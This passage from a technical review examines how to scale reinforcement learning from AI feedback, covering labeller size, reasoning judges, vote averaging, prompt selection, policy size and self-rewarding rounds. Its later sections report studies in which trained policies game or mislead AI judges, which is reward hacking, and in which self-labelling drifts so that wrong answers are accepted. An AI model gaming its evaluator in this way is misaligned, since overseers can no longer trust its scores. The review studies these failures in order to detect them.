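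When the preferred answer was the longer one, the reward model was right 82% of the time almost from the start, and this barely changed. When the preferred answer was shorter, accuracy began at 57% and rose slowly with more data. These training curves suggest that the model first learned to favour longer answers, then spent most of its training learning the exceptions from the later labels. An AI labeller that favours length will mislabel many of those exceptions, so adding more of its labels can't teach them to the model in the same way.

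The 72B run also had a sudden drop in training loss after about 12.6 million pairs. A forecast fitted to the earlier part of the curve would have missed it.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from adding AI labels, which may be cheaper but more biased, to human labels when training a model to summarize. They fitted a reward model to the whole human dataset plus an equally large AI-labelled one. The resulting policy won 71% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and people liked the two policies equally when they compared them directly.

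This was a hard test for mixing human and AI labels, because the 92,000 human labels had probably already produced most of the available gain. The AI-labelled pairs also came from different policies, so the experiment changed the responses as well as the labels. It shows that doubling a large human dataset with AI labels didn't help on this task, but it is weak evidence about whether they would help a team with only 1,000 human labels.

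The kitten-type pairs show when mixing should work. Give the AI estimate a weight of $w$ and the human estimate $1-w$. With $n_{\text{AI}}$ and $n_{\text{H}}$ labels, the expected squared error is

$$w^2\left[(q-h)^2+\frac{q(1-q)}{n_{\text{AI}}}\right]+(1-w)^2\,\frac{h(1-h)}{n_{\text{H}}}.$$

With 100 human labels and no AI labels, the error is 0.0024. Pooling them with 100 AI labels, so that $w$ is one half, raises the error to 0.0068 if the AI labeller is off by 15 percentage points, but lowers it to 0.0013 if the labeller is off by only two. Adding a huge AI dataset is riskier still, because $w$ approaches 1 and the human labels have little effect on the result.

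A team should therefore measure the labeller's bias separately for different kinds of pairs, use AI labels where the bias is small, and have people label the rest. Liu and colleagues use a similar process. They find human-labelled pairs that the current reward model gets wrong, then collect more pairs like them, which AI judges label with human examples in the prompt. Constitutional AI instead divides the work by subject, using AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

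Runs that test whether a mixture of human and AI labels is worth its cost should have equal budgets. At Lee and colleagues' prices, $6,700 buys 10,000 human labels, about 112,000 AI labels, or 5,000 human labels and 56,000 AI labels. Running all three at this budget and again at a tenth of it would show whether the best mix changes as the budget grows.

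## Testing whether a stronger labeller helps

Collecting more labels from one model repeats its consistent mistakes, while a stronger labeller may make fewer of them. Developers can strengthen a labeller by switching to a larger or better-trained model, or by using more computation on each judgement, either by having the same model reason for longer or by averaging several of its verdicts on the same pair. A team that replaces a small model that answers immediately with a large one that reasons has changed both the model and the computation per judgement, so it can't tell which change was worth its cost.

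### What to hold fixed

Every labeller should judge the same response pairs, in both orders. The team then fits reward models of the same size from the same checkpoint and trains copies of one policy for the same number of steps. The stronger model must not write any of the responses, because the policy could then improve by imitating it.

Some pipelines discard pairs on which the labeller changes its preference when the order of the two responses is swapped. A labeller with strong position bias would then have fewer and easier pairs than the others. The team should keep every pair, or discard the same ones for all labellers.

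The labelling prompt is harder to hold fixed fairly, because a prompt tuned for one model can put another at a disadvantage. Using the same prompt isolates the effect of the model, but developers will also want to compare the labellers using the best prompt for each, chosen on pairs of responses that are not used in the comparison.

Some labellers also give more confident soft labels than others. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a label of 0.6 trains the reward model towards a gap of 0.41 between the two scores, and a label of 0.99 towards a gap of 4.6. Wider gaps weaken the effect of the KL penalty, so the team should compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

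### From the smallest PaLM 2 to the largest

On their summarisation task, Lee and colleagues measured how the labeller's size affected both the labels and the finished policy. They changed only the labeller, always starting the reward model and the policy from the smallest PaLM 2.

| Measurement | Smallest labeller | Middle labeller | Largest labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 62.7% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
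| Reward-model accuracy | 66.4% | no result | 74.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model | 68% | no result | 71% |
| Win rate corrected for length | 59% | no result | 59% |

Agreement rose by 11 points from the smallest labeller to the middle one, but by only four from the middle one to the largest. Lee and colleagues give no parameter counts, so nobody can fit a curve to these three data points. There are only two data points for the policy.

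The largest labeller's advantage over the smallest shrank at every stage. Chance is 50% in each row, so the margins above chance are roughly comparable. The largest labeller's margin was 2.2 times the smallest's for agreement, 1.5 times for reward-model accuracy and 1.2 times for the win rate. After the length correction, the two margins were the same.

The bigger labeller produced a large gain in agreement but none in the corrected win rate, so a team that measured only one of them would have reached a different conclusion depending on which it chose.

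### Why the advantage might have disappeared

Labeller size may really have made little difference, because the reward model averaged out the small labeller's extra mistakes. If those mistakes were random, the information in each label would be proportional to $(2A-1)^2$, where $A$ is the agreement rate. (Random disagreement among people lowers this figure by the same factor for both labellers, so it doesn't affect the ratio.) The ratio is

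$$\left(\frac{2\times0.780-1}{2\times0.627-1}\right)^2=\left(\frac{0.560}{0.254}\right)^2\approx 4.9.$$

The 92,000 labels from the smallest model would then be as useful as about 19,000 from the largest. That is still far more than the roughly 5,000 at which Lee and colleagues' reward models had nearly stopped improving, so the two policies should have performed about equally well.

But the two reward models should also have been about equally accurate, and their accuracies were 7.8 points apart. Some of the small labeller's mistakes were probably consistent enough for the reward model to learn them. A team can check by comparing both labellers at, for example, 2,000 and 50,000 labels. If the gap closes as labels are added, most of the small labeller's extra mistakes were random, and buying more of its labels is an alternative to buying a better labeller. If the gap stays, most of those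 mistakes were systematic.

The study may also have been too small to detect a real difference. A gap of three points with a p-value of 0.07 implies a 95% interval from roughly zero to six points, and a six-point gain would be worth paying for a stronger labeller. The corrected win rates are at least as uncertain, so the fact that both were 59% doesn't show that the policies were equally good.

Another possible explanation is that the policy was too small to write much better summaries, however good its labels. Lee and colleagues' results count against this. When the smallest PaLM 2 scored responses directly, without a reward model, a policy of the same size won 74% of comparisons with the starting model, or 65% after the length correction. The policy trained on the largest labeller's choices had therefore not reached its limit at 59%.

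The result was similar for helpful dialogue. The policy's win rate was 66% when the smallest model, the same checkpoint the policy started from, scored responses directly. It was 63% when labels from the largest model were used to train a reward model. The three-point gap may be noise here too, but a much larger labeller didn't produce a much better policy.

The reward model is a more likely bottleneck than the policy, since the largest labeller's labels reached the policy only through the smallest PaLM 2, which served as the reward model. Training a larger reward model on each set of labels, and a new policy with each reward model, would test this. If the two policies then differ in performance, the small reward model had obscured the difference between the labellers.

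### A task with known success

Simulated robot control avoids the noise of human comparisons because the simulator records whether the robot succeeded. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on eight tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. A language model read two short stretches of movement, written out as coordinates, and chose the one that better served the goal. A reward model learned from these choices while the arm practised, using up to 2,000 queries per run. The study checked the labels against the simulator's own reward.

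Most of the runs used GPT-4o mini. The researchers repeated the drawer task with the larger GPT-4o, which labelled pairs more accurately, called more of them ties and produced a better policy. GPT-4o cost about 20 times as much per token.

This supports the idea that a stronger labeller can help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of labelling. The language model also wrote imaginary movements that reached the goal better than the ones it had just judged, and each became the winner of a new training pair. Without these examples, success rates were notably poor, so GPT-4o's advantage may have come from writing better ones. Four runs would separate the two effects, with each model's labels used once with its own examples and once with the other model's.

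The higher label accuracy is also hard to interpret because the pairs came from the policy as it learned. On the button task, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 64.8% to 72.3% when Tu and colleagues added the imaginary movements, although they did nothing to improve its judgement. They attribute the rise to the improved policy, which produced more varied movements that were easier to judge. Higher label accuracy can therefore be a result of a better policy as well as a cause of it. Having both models judge the same stored pairs would remove this effect.

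Tu and colleagues still recommend cheaper models as better value. Their experiment doesn't test that, because both models had the same number of queries. At a twentieth of the price, GPT-4o mini could have labelled up to 40,000 pairs for the cost of GPT-4o's 2,000, and it is unknown which set of labels would have trained the better policy.

### Labeller size and reasoning in Constitutional AI

Before training any policy on AI labels, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had reason to expect larger models to give better labels. They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on 438 pairs of responses that they had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 217 new pairs for this set, mostly as subtle tests of harmlessness, because models already chose correctly on well over 90% of the older ones. Accuracy rose with model size, and the larger models became significantly more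 accurate when they wrote out their reasoning. From this trend, the researchers expected models above 52 billion parameters to match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

That forecast concerns only the accuracy of the labels, not the behaviour of policies trained on them. Crowd workers judged the policy trained on labels made with reasoning to be slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on labels made without it. However, the labels without reasoning came from a pretrained model, while those with reasoning came from a model already trained to be helpful, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

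Reasoning also made the soft labels overconfident. The labeller's written reasoning usually settled on one option before it gave its answer, so the probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which discards most of the information about confidence but keeps the score gaps small. A study of reasoning labellers should report whether and how it adjusted the probabilities, since the adjustment may matter as much as the reasoning.

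### Averaging several verdicts

A labeller that samples its reasoning can reach different verdicts on the same pair, and averaging them should remove some of the randomness. It can't remove an error that most of the samples share. Suppose that on 80% of pairs each sample is right with probability 0.7, and on the other 20% with probability 0.4. A majority vote then has these accuracies:

| Samples per pair | Accuracy |
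|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 15 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 80% |

With more votes, the labeller becomes nearly always right on pairs where its usual verdict is correct and nearly always wrong on the rest. Its accuracy therefore levels off at the share of pairs where its usual verdict is correct.

Results on averaging several samples conflict. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging five. Lee and colleagues found that averaging 16 lowered agreement by roughly two to five points, and that averaging four gave nearly the same results.

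The baseline may explain the fall. Lee and colleagues compared the averages with a single piece of reasoning written at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. The averaged runs used higher temperatures, which probably made each piece of reasoning worse, so the comparison mixed any gain from averaging with a loss from random sampling. A run with one sample at each temperature would have separated the two effects.

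Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, report both baselines. They trained a 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to write its own criteria for each prompt, criticise the responses and score each from 1 to 10. To use more computation, they sampled several judgements and added up the scores. They also trained a second model to recognise bad judgements and leave out the worse half. The figures are averages over four benchmarks for reward models:

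| Judgements per item | All counted | Worse half removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, temperature zero | 69.9 | no result |
| 1, sampled | 67.9 | no result |
| 8, sampled | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32, sampled | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Sampling at random lowered the score by two points, and most of the 2.7-point gain from eight judgements recovered that loss. Compared with the judge at temperature zero, 32 judgements gained 1.1 points, or 2.9 with filtering. Going from eight judgements to 32 quadrupled the cost and added less than a point.

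The gain also varied by benchmark. Plain voting with 32 judgements raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.5% on RewardBench, but only from 64.7% to 65.3% on human preference pairs from Frick and colleagues' benchmark. The human pairs are closer to what RLAIF needs, and Frick and colleagues had found that higher RewardBench scores were not associated with better policies.

Liu and colleagues also found that, on RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way. They conclude that extra judgements can be more effective than extra parameters. But the larger model is a mixture of experts and uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. If the judgements are equally long, 32 votes from the small model take about 23 times as much arithmetic as one from the large model. The result therefore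 isn't evidence that voting makes better use of compute, though the small judge needs less memory, and some developers may prefer it for that reason.

DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, did worse at judging 300 RewardBench items than a 236-billion-parameter model from the same company. Unlike R1, the other model had been trained as a judge, so the result mainly shows that reasoning developed for mathematics and code doesn't automatically make a model a good labeller. The study didn't train policies with any of these judges.

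### Long reasoning as the training reward

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained policies in the 2026 experiments that used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to predict the gold judge's scores from 0 to 9, then used each of these smaller judges to reward three different policies. They measured each smaller judge's agreement with the gold judge using Krippendorff's alpha on 738 held-out examples.

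| Judge used as the reward | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 0.799 | Fell most among the 8B reasoning judges trained by imitation |
| 8B, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 0.860 | Better, but below long reasoning |
| 8B, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |
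| 4B, long reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |

Agreement didn't predict these outcomes. Three judges each had an agreement of 0.86, but the policies trained against them had three different outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement in the table, which had rubrics from the gold judge but didn't reason, still led to overoptimisation.

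Among judges that didn't reason, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones generally delayed the decline and led to a higher peak. A developer who stops training at the peak would benefit from a larger judge, but needs an independent evaluator to find the peak because the judge's own score was still rising. A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline.

Reasoning helped more than size, perhaps with a similar amount of computation. The arithmetic for one judgement is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the prompt and response take 1,000 tokens, the 8B judge with 980 tokens of reasoning needs only about 13% more arithmetic than the 14B judge without any. The 8B judge takes much longer, though, because a model reads its input all at once but writes one token at a time. The researchers gave the reasoning judges as many graphics processors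 as the policy, 32 each, over roughly 120 hours of training.

This result has limited implications for RLAIF because the successful judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The judges that didn't reason had seen only its scores and, in one case, its rubrics. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of the gold judge's reasoning, the policies went wrong in the same way as with judges that didn't reason. Qwen3 judges with no fine-tuning improved the policies very little. The benefit therefore came from reasoning like the evaluator, and a developer whose real standard is human preference has no such reasoning to copy.

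The high gold scores also didn't mean that the policies had improved. The researchers found that the policies got these scores by misleading the gold judge, and adding warnings to the judge's prompt didn't stop this. The small reasoning judge had apparently copied the gold judge so well that it shared this weakness, which the policies learned to exploit.

The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Plotting only the evaluator's score would have made the stronger labeller's result look excellent. A sudden acceleration like this is a reason to stop and have people read the responses.

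Comparing responses in pairs gave the same pattern. An 8B judge agreed with the gold judge's choices 94.8% of the time with reasoning and 90.0% without. Only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept a high gold score, and that policy also learned to mislead. Training took about six times as long as with single scores, because the judge compared every response with all the others in its group.

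### General capability and agreement with experts

A newer model that is better at most tasks may still be no better at the judgement a developer needs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers had rated the proposals, and a model had to pick the one in each pair that an experienced researcher rated higher. The estimated accuracy of other experts was 77%. The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored above the range expected from guessing.

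Even that 60% is weak evidence. The standard error on 92 pairs is about five points, and if 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both formats. But both formats used the same pairs, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

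Experts also found the task difficult, and before they discussed the proposals, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. They then kept only judgements made with strong confidence, which raised agreement to 68%, and required a clear gap between the two ratings. The benchmark therefore leaves out most of the pairs whose right answer is doubtful, and the models still did poorly on the remaining pairs.

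A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the experts nor the models had a fair chance, since the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. More time and better tools might raise both figures, but those limits don't explain why the experts agreed with each other so much more often than the models agreed with them.

Some of the models' errors came from the labelling prompt. When both proposals answered the same research question, models gave too much weight to how well each answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points. This result covers only 18 pairs, but it suggests that a simple change to the prompt can improve accuracy more than a new model can.

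TASTE measures one unusual kind of judgement and involves no training, so it can't show that these models would be poor labellers for summaries or chat. But its results suggest that developers should measure agreement again, on pairs from their own task, before paying for a newer model to relabel a dataset.

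## Testing more training, larger policies and repeated rounds

Once the labels and reward model are ready, a developer can scale up the reinforcement learning itself by training for longer or starting from a larger policy. The developer can also repeat the whole cycle, so that each trained policy writes the responses for the next round and sometimes labels them too.

### What the compute buys

Writing responses takes much of the compute in this stage. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, therefore measure the size of a run by the number of responses the policy writes:

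$$C=P\times n\times T.$$

Here $P$ is the number of prompts in each update, $n$ is the number of responses to each prompt, and $T$ is the number of updates. With $P = 64$, $n = 16$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the policy writes about a million responses.

Doubling any of these numbers doubles $C$, but the effects differ. More updates let the policy move further from its starting point. More prompts make each update less dependent on a few requests. More responses per prompt improve the estimate of that prompt's average score and make the policy more likely to produce a rare good response.

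Changing one quantity often changes another. Going from 4 to 16 responses per prompt makes each update four times as large, so a run with a fixed budget can make only a quarter as many updates. Researchers can hold $T$ fixed to see whether extra responses help at all, or hold $C$ fixed to see whether they are the best use of the compute. Larger updates also suit a higher learning rate, and Cheng and colleagues found that scaling the rate with the square root of the update size worked better than keeping it constant or scaling it linearly. Researchers who use one learning rate throughout could mistake poor tuning for diminishing returns.

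### Diminishing returns in 2024

Hou and colleagues varied most of these quantities in one project, training more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters. The training reward kept rising after scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming) had nearly levelled off.

They also compared two reward models and several values of $n$, keeping the number of updates the same. The table gives the 9B policy's average score after PPO training on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The starting model scored 50.7.

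| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |

With four responses per prompt, the larger reward model added 1.2 points. Quadrupling the responses added 0.7 points with the small reward model but only 0.1 with the large one. A team that tested each change separately from the 9B baseline might have expected a combined gain of 1.9 points, but the actual gain was 1.3. The combination is therefore worth testing as well as each change by itself.

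These differences are small, and one of the tests, GPQA, has only a few hundred science questions, so each score on it has a standard error of about two points. But when Hou and colleagues repeated the four-response comparison with a different training algorithm, the larger reward model raised all five scores, so the small improvement is probably real.

On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of chat quality, the smaller reward model gave clearly better results than the larger one, and sampling 16 responses per prompt gave significantly worse results than sampling fewer. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model had learned the noise in the preference data.

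The reward models learned from both chat preferences and labels marking answers to mathematics and programming questions as right or wrong. The five tests in the table have known answers, so they mostly show the benefit of the correctness labels. AlignBench is closer to what AI preference labels are used for, and the larger reward model didn't help there. The gains may differ in size with AI labels, but evaluators still need to check the training reward against separate tests.

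More varied prompts were much more useful for training the reward model. In a separate mathematics experiment, Hou and colleagues found that adding questions improved the reward model's best-of-N choices more than adding the same number of solutions to existing questions.

### When more prompts don't help

Shen, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance tested a much larger increase in prompts in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They added five million new prompts to an existing million, but the trained policy didn't improve. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 updates and then declined.

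To find out why, the researchers looked at the rewards. Their reward model compared each response with a reference, which was the known answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model for other tasks. A score of 0.5 meant that the reward model rated the two equally good. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that many of the high-scoring ones exploited the reward model and were worse than the reference. Exploitation was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

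Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, reasoning that these were harder and less open to exploitation. With this selection, the policy kept improving between 2,000 and 4,000 updates, while the baseline, trained on the original million prompts, levelled off. Raising the selected share to 20% or 50% made the results worse. They conclude that good training prompts are scarce.

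That explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed both the number of prompts and their scores. The selection started from the lowest scores, so every prompt added at 20% or 50% had a higher score than those already chosen. The results show that adding these prompts did harm, but not that adding more prompts with similarly low scores would. To separate the two effects, a team could train on random samples of different sizes from the lowest-scoring 10%.

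The choice of prompts still mattered for a large model. Shen and colleagues combined prompt selection with an early emphasis on mathematics and code, and human evaluators' overall score for a policy of about 150 billion parameters rose from 64.4 to 67.6. They also found that RLHF did only about as well as taking the best of five responses from the fine-tuned model, so the best-of-N comparison is worth running even at this scale.

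### Smooth curves with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning can improve a model steadily over very long runs when a program checks the answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such experiments, mostly in mathematics with some programming. They described the share of correct answers, $R_C$, after compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

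$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

The curve starts at a score of $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling of $A$. Half of the total gain occurs by the time $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8B model closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Three independent runs of the same recipe gave values of $A$ that varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences between recipes may be noise.

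Short runs can mislead because they show how fast a model improves but not its ceiling. Larger updates and longer responses both slowed training at first but led to a higher ceiling, so a team with a small budget would have preferred the settings that did worse in the end. Some runs with small updates also stopped improving on other tests while their score on held-out questions from the training set kept rising, so even a checkable reward doesn't guarantee wider progress.

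Khatri and colleagues found that changing $n$ from 8 to 32, while keeping the total number of responses per update fixed, hardly affected the curve. Cheng and colleagues tested values up to 2,048, using about 120,000 GPU-hours and three starting models. The best $n$ rose with the budget and then levelled off, at 512 with 32 easy problems per update and at a lower value on hard problems. On easy problems, extra responses mainly made the policy more reliable at what it could already solve, while on hard ones they helped it find rare correct solutions.

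Researchers have since extended this work to study how much compute to spend before reinforcement learning begins. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses chess because a program can verify every move.

### Why AI preferences may not follow the same curve

In these studies, the reward and the goal are nearly the same. A higher share of correct answers on new questions means the model has become better at answering them. With AI preferences, the equivalent score shows only how highly the reward model or the labeller rates the new responses. Hou and colleagues' training reward rose steadily, so a smooth curve might have fitted it well even though results on MATH barely changed.

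The S-shaped curve also can't represent a decline, because it only rises towards its ceiling. Under overoptimisation, true quality peaks and then falls, so a curve fitted before the peak would predict further gains.

Shen and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. Test scores improved throughout training on tasks that programs checked. On tasks where a reward model compared responses with a known answer, scores improved until about update 2,800. Scores peaked at about update 2,100 and then declined on tasks where the reward model had no known answer. But the three groups contained different tasks, so the reward may not explain the whole difference in scores.

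A cleaner test keeps the task the same and changes only the reward. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems. AI judges marked each solution right or wrong without seeing the answer key, and a separate check against the key measured true accuracy.

Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points. Yet the judges accepted more and more answers in every combination for which Wang recorded acceptance rates. With a 3B judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1B judge from the OLMo 2 family, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

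As a control, Wang then trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger one gained 5.4 points, so the judges' feedback was the reason it had not improved earlier. The smaller one gained only 2.2 points, which may be noise, so its accuracy might have stayed flat under any reward in such a short run.

A team planning to use RLAIF on tasks that can't be checked automatically could first run this experiment on a task that a program can check. If the judge's score stops tracking true accuracy there, a smooth rise in the judge's score on other tasks is weak evidence of improvement. A score that tracks accuracy throughout is reassuring, but the result may not carry over to a task like writing, where the judge's taste may be easier or harder to exploit than its grading of mathematics.

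### Do larger policies gain less?

Hou and colleagues also trained policies of different sizes with the same reward model and method. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B one, which they describe as inverse scaling.

A larger policy starts with higher scores, though, so it has fewer errors left to remove. The 9B policy started at an average of 32.3% on these three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The 200B policy gained 1.9 points, which would be the same share of its errors only if it had started at about 71%. That would have been very high for an ordinary chat model in 2024, so the higher starting score probably explains only part of the smaller gain.

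A reward model that is too weak for the larger policy could also reduce the gain. But Hou and colleagues saw the same pattern with a 200B reward model, so matching the sizes didn't remove it. Their method of rescaling rewards may have contributed, though they didn't test this. For each prompt, they subtracted the average score of its responses and divided by the standard deviation. If a large policy answers an easy question correctly every time, the remaining differences in score are mostly noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies them.

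A fairer comparison would choose training prompts and test questions for each policy so that all the policies start at about the same accuracy, such as 40%. People could also compare each trained policy with its own starting version. If the largest policy still gains least, inverse scaling becomes a much better explanation than limited headroom.

A larger policy can gain less from training and still be the better choice. Khatri and colleagues compared their 8B model with Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time from a much larger total. Scout reached a much higher ceiling and passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues asked which model ends up better, while Hou and colleagues asked how much training added. A study should report the starting score, the final score and the gain, because a claim about policy size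 can be true of one and false of another.

With AI feedback, a larger policy might also become better at exploiting the labeller. Wang found no consistent effect of policy size on this, but tested only two sizes, both very small. The judge's quality had a clearer effect. By the end of training, a 7B Qwen judge accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 54% of the larger one's, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies of up to 32 billion parameters exploited a flawed reward less as they grew but never stopped, so a larger policy does not remove the need for a better reward. Even with a better reward and clean data, the largest policy had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%.

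### When the policy labels its own responses

In the most ambitious version of RLAIF, the policy is also the labeller, so an improvement in one might improve the other. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested this with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of scoring responses. Each round then had four steps:

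1. The current model writes four responses to each new prompt.
2. It scores each response out of 5, three times, and the researchers average the scores.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the result starts the next round.

| Model | Win rate over GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
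| Fine-tuned only | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round of self-labelling | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but so did response length, and GPT-4, the evaluator, may have favoured longer responses. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models by a growing margin. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

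The improvement in judging is less certain. The test had about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs of responses, so a three-point rise is a net change of about 15 pairs.

The experiment also doesn't show that repeating the cycle caused the gains. The first round of self-labelling used 3,964 pairs and the second added 6,942, so the final model had seen many more labels. Three runs with the same total of about 10,900 pairs would separate the possible causes:

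| Run | Who writes the later pairs | Who labels them |
|---|---|---|
| One large round | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model |
| New responses only | Updated model | Fine-tuned model |
| Full self-labelling | Updated model | Updated model |

If new responses beat one large round, the benefit came from labelling text that the current policy writes. The results would show that the model had become a more useful labeller only if full self-labelling beat new responses.

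### When the gains stop

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method for four rounds with Llama 3 8B, preferring the shorter response when scores were close. The model's length-corrected win rates over GPT-4 Turbo in the four rounds were 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%. Average length stayed near 2,000 characters, so self-labelling can raise win rates judged by an AI without making responses longer. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult prompts, the score fell from 28.2% to 27.3% in the last round, well within the margin of error of about two points. The gains had slowed, but one flat round isn't enough to show that further rounds wouldn't help.

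The same study tried to delay the plateau by training the model's judgement too. The model compared pairs of its own verdicts on the same response, and DPO trained it on the verdicts it preferred. With this addition, the corrected win rate reached 39.4% in the fourth round. But after two rounds, the average score the model gave a fixed set of responses had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement didn't last.

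Gains also stopped early when the questions had known answers. In *EvoCoT* (2025), most models trained on their own reasoning for such questions stopped improving after one or two rounds. One small Qwen model's average rose from 63.6 to 66.7 in two rounds and no further, while Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly and then got worse.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewards answers that match the majority of the model's own attempts, and gives a condition for further progress. Training should remain useful as long as the majority is right more often than a single attempt. For preferences, the equivalent condition is that the labeller's favourite response is better than a typical response from the same policy. Evaluators can check this before each round by comparing the two. If the favourite wins 65% of the time in the first round and 51% in the fourth, there is little to gain from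 another round.

Some self-rewards only strengthen what the model already tends to write. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which gives theoretical guarantees for repeated rounds, uses the logarithm of the policy's own probability for a response as the reward. Put that reward into the KL-penalised objective for reinforcement learning, with equal weight on the reward and the penalty and with the current policy as the starting point. The best possible new policy is then

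$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)^2.$$

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. The first answer's share rises to 69% after one ideal round, 84% after two and 96% after three. Accuracy therefore rises from 60% to 96% if the first answer is right, but falls from 40% to 4% if it is wrong, even though the model has become more confident. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that rewards based on a model's own confidence first raise performance and then lower it. As in this example, how well they work depends on whether the model's initial confidence matches correctness.

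### Telling improvement from drift

When the labeller changes every round, its scores from different rounds are not directly comparable. A team should keep a copy of the first labeller and score every policy with that copy, the current labeller and an evaluator that played no part in training.

| Current labeller's score | First labeller's score | Independent evaluator's verdict | Likely explanation |
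|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The labeller has become more generous |
| Rises | Rises | Flat | The policy has learned the labeller's taste |
| Flat | Flat | Rises | The policy has improved, but the labeller can't detect it |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The policy has improved, unless all three share a bias |

Different models may well share the same biases. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4B Qwen3 model label its own answers to GSM8K questions, then trained it on the resulting pairs. Zhou measured accuracy against an answer key that the labeller never saw. After training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A 14B model also accepted 77% of the wrong answers, and in one run, models from three families unanimously accepted 55% of them.

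Training on the answer key instead of self-labels raised accuracy by about three points and barely changed the labeller's error, so the self-labels caused the drift. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, acceptance rose sharply in three runs and not at all in the other two, so a single run could miss the drift and make self-labelling look safe.

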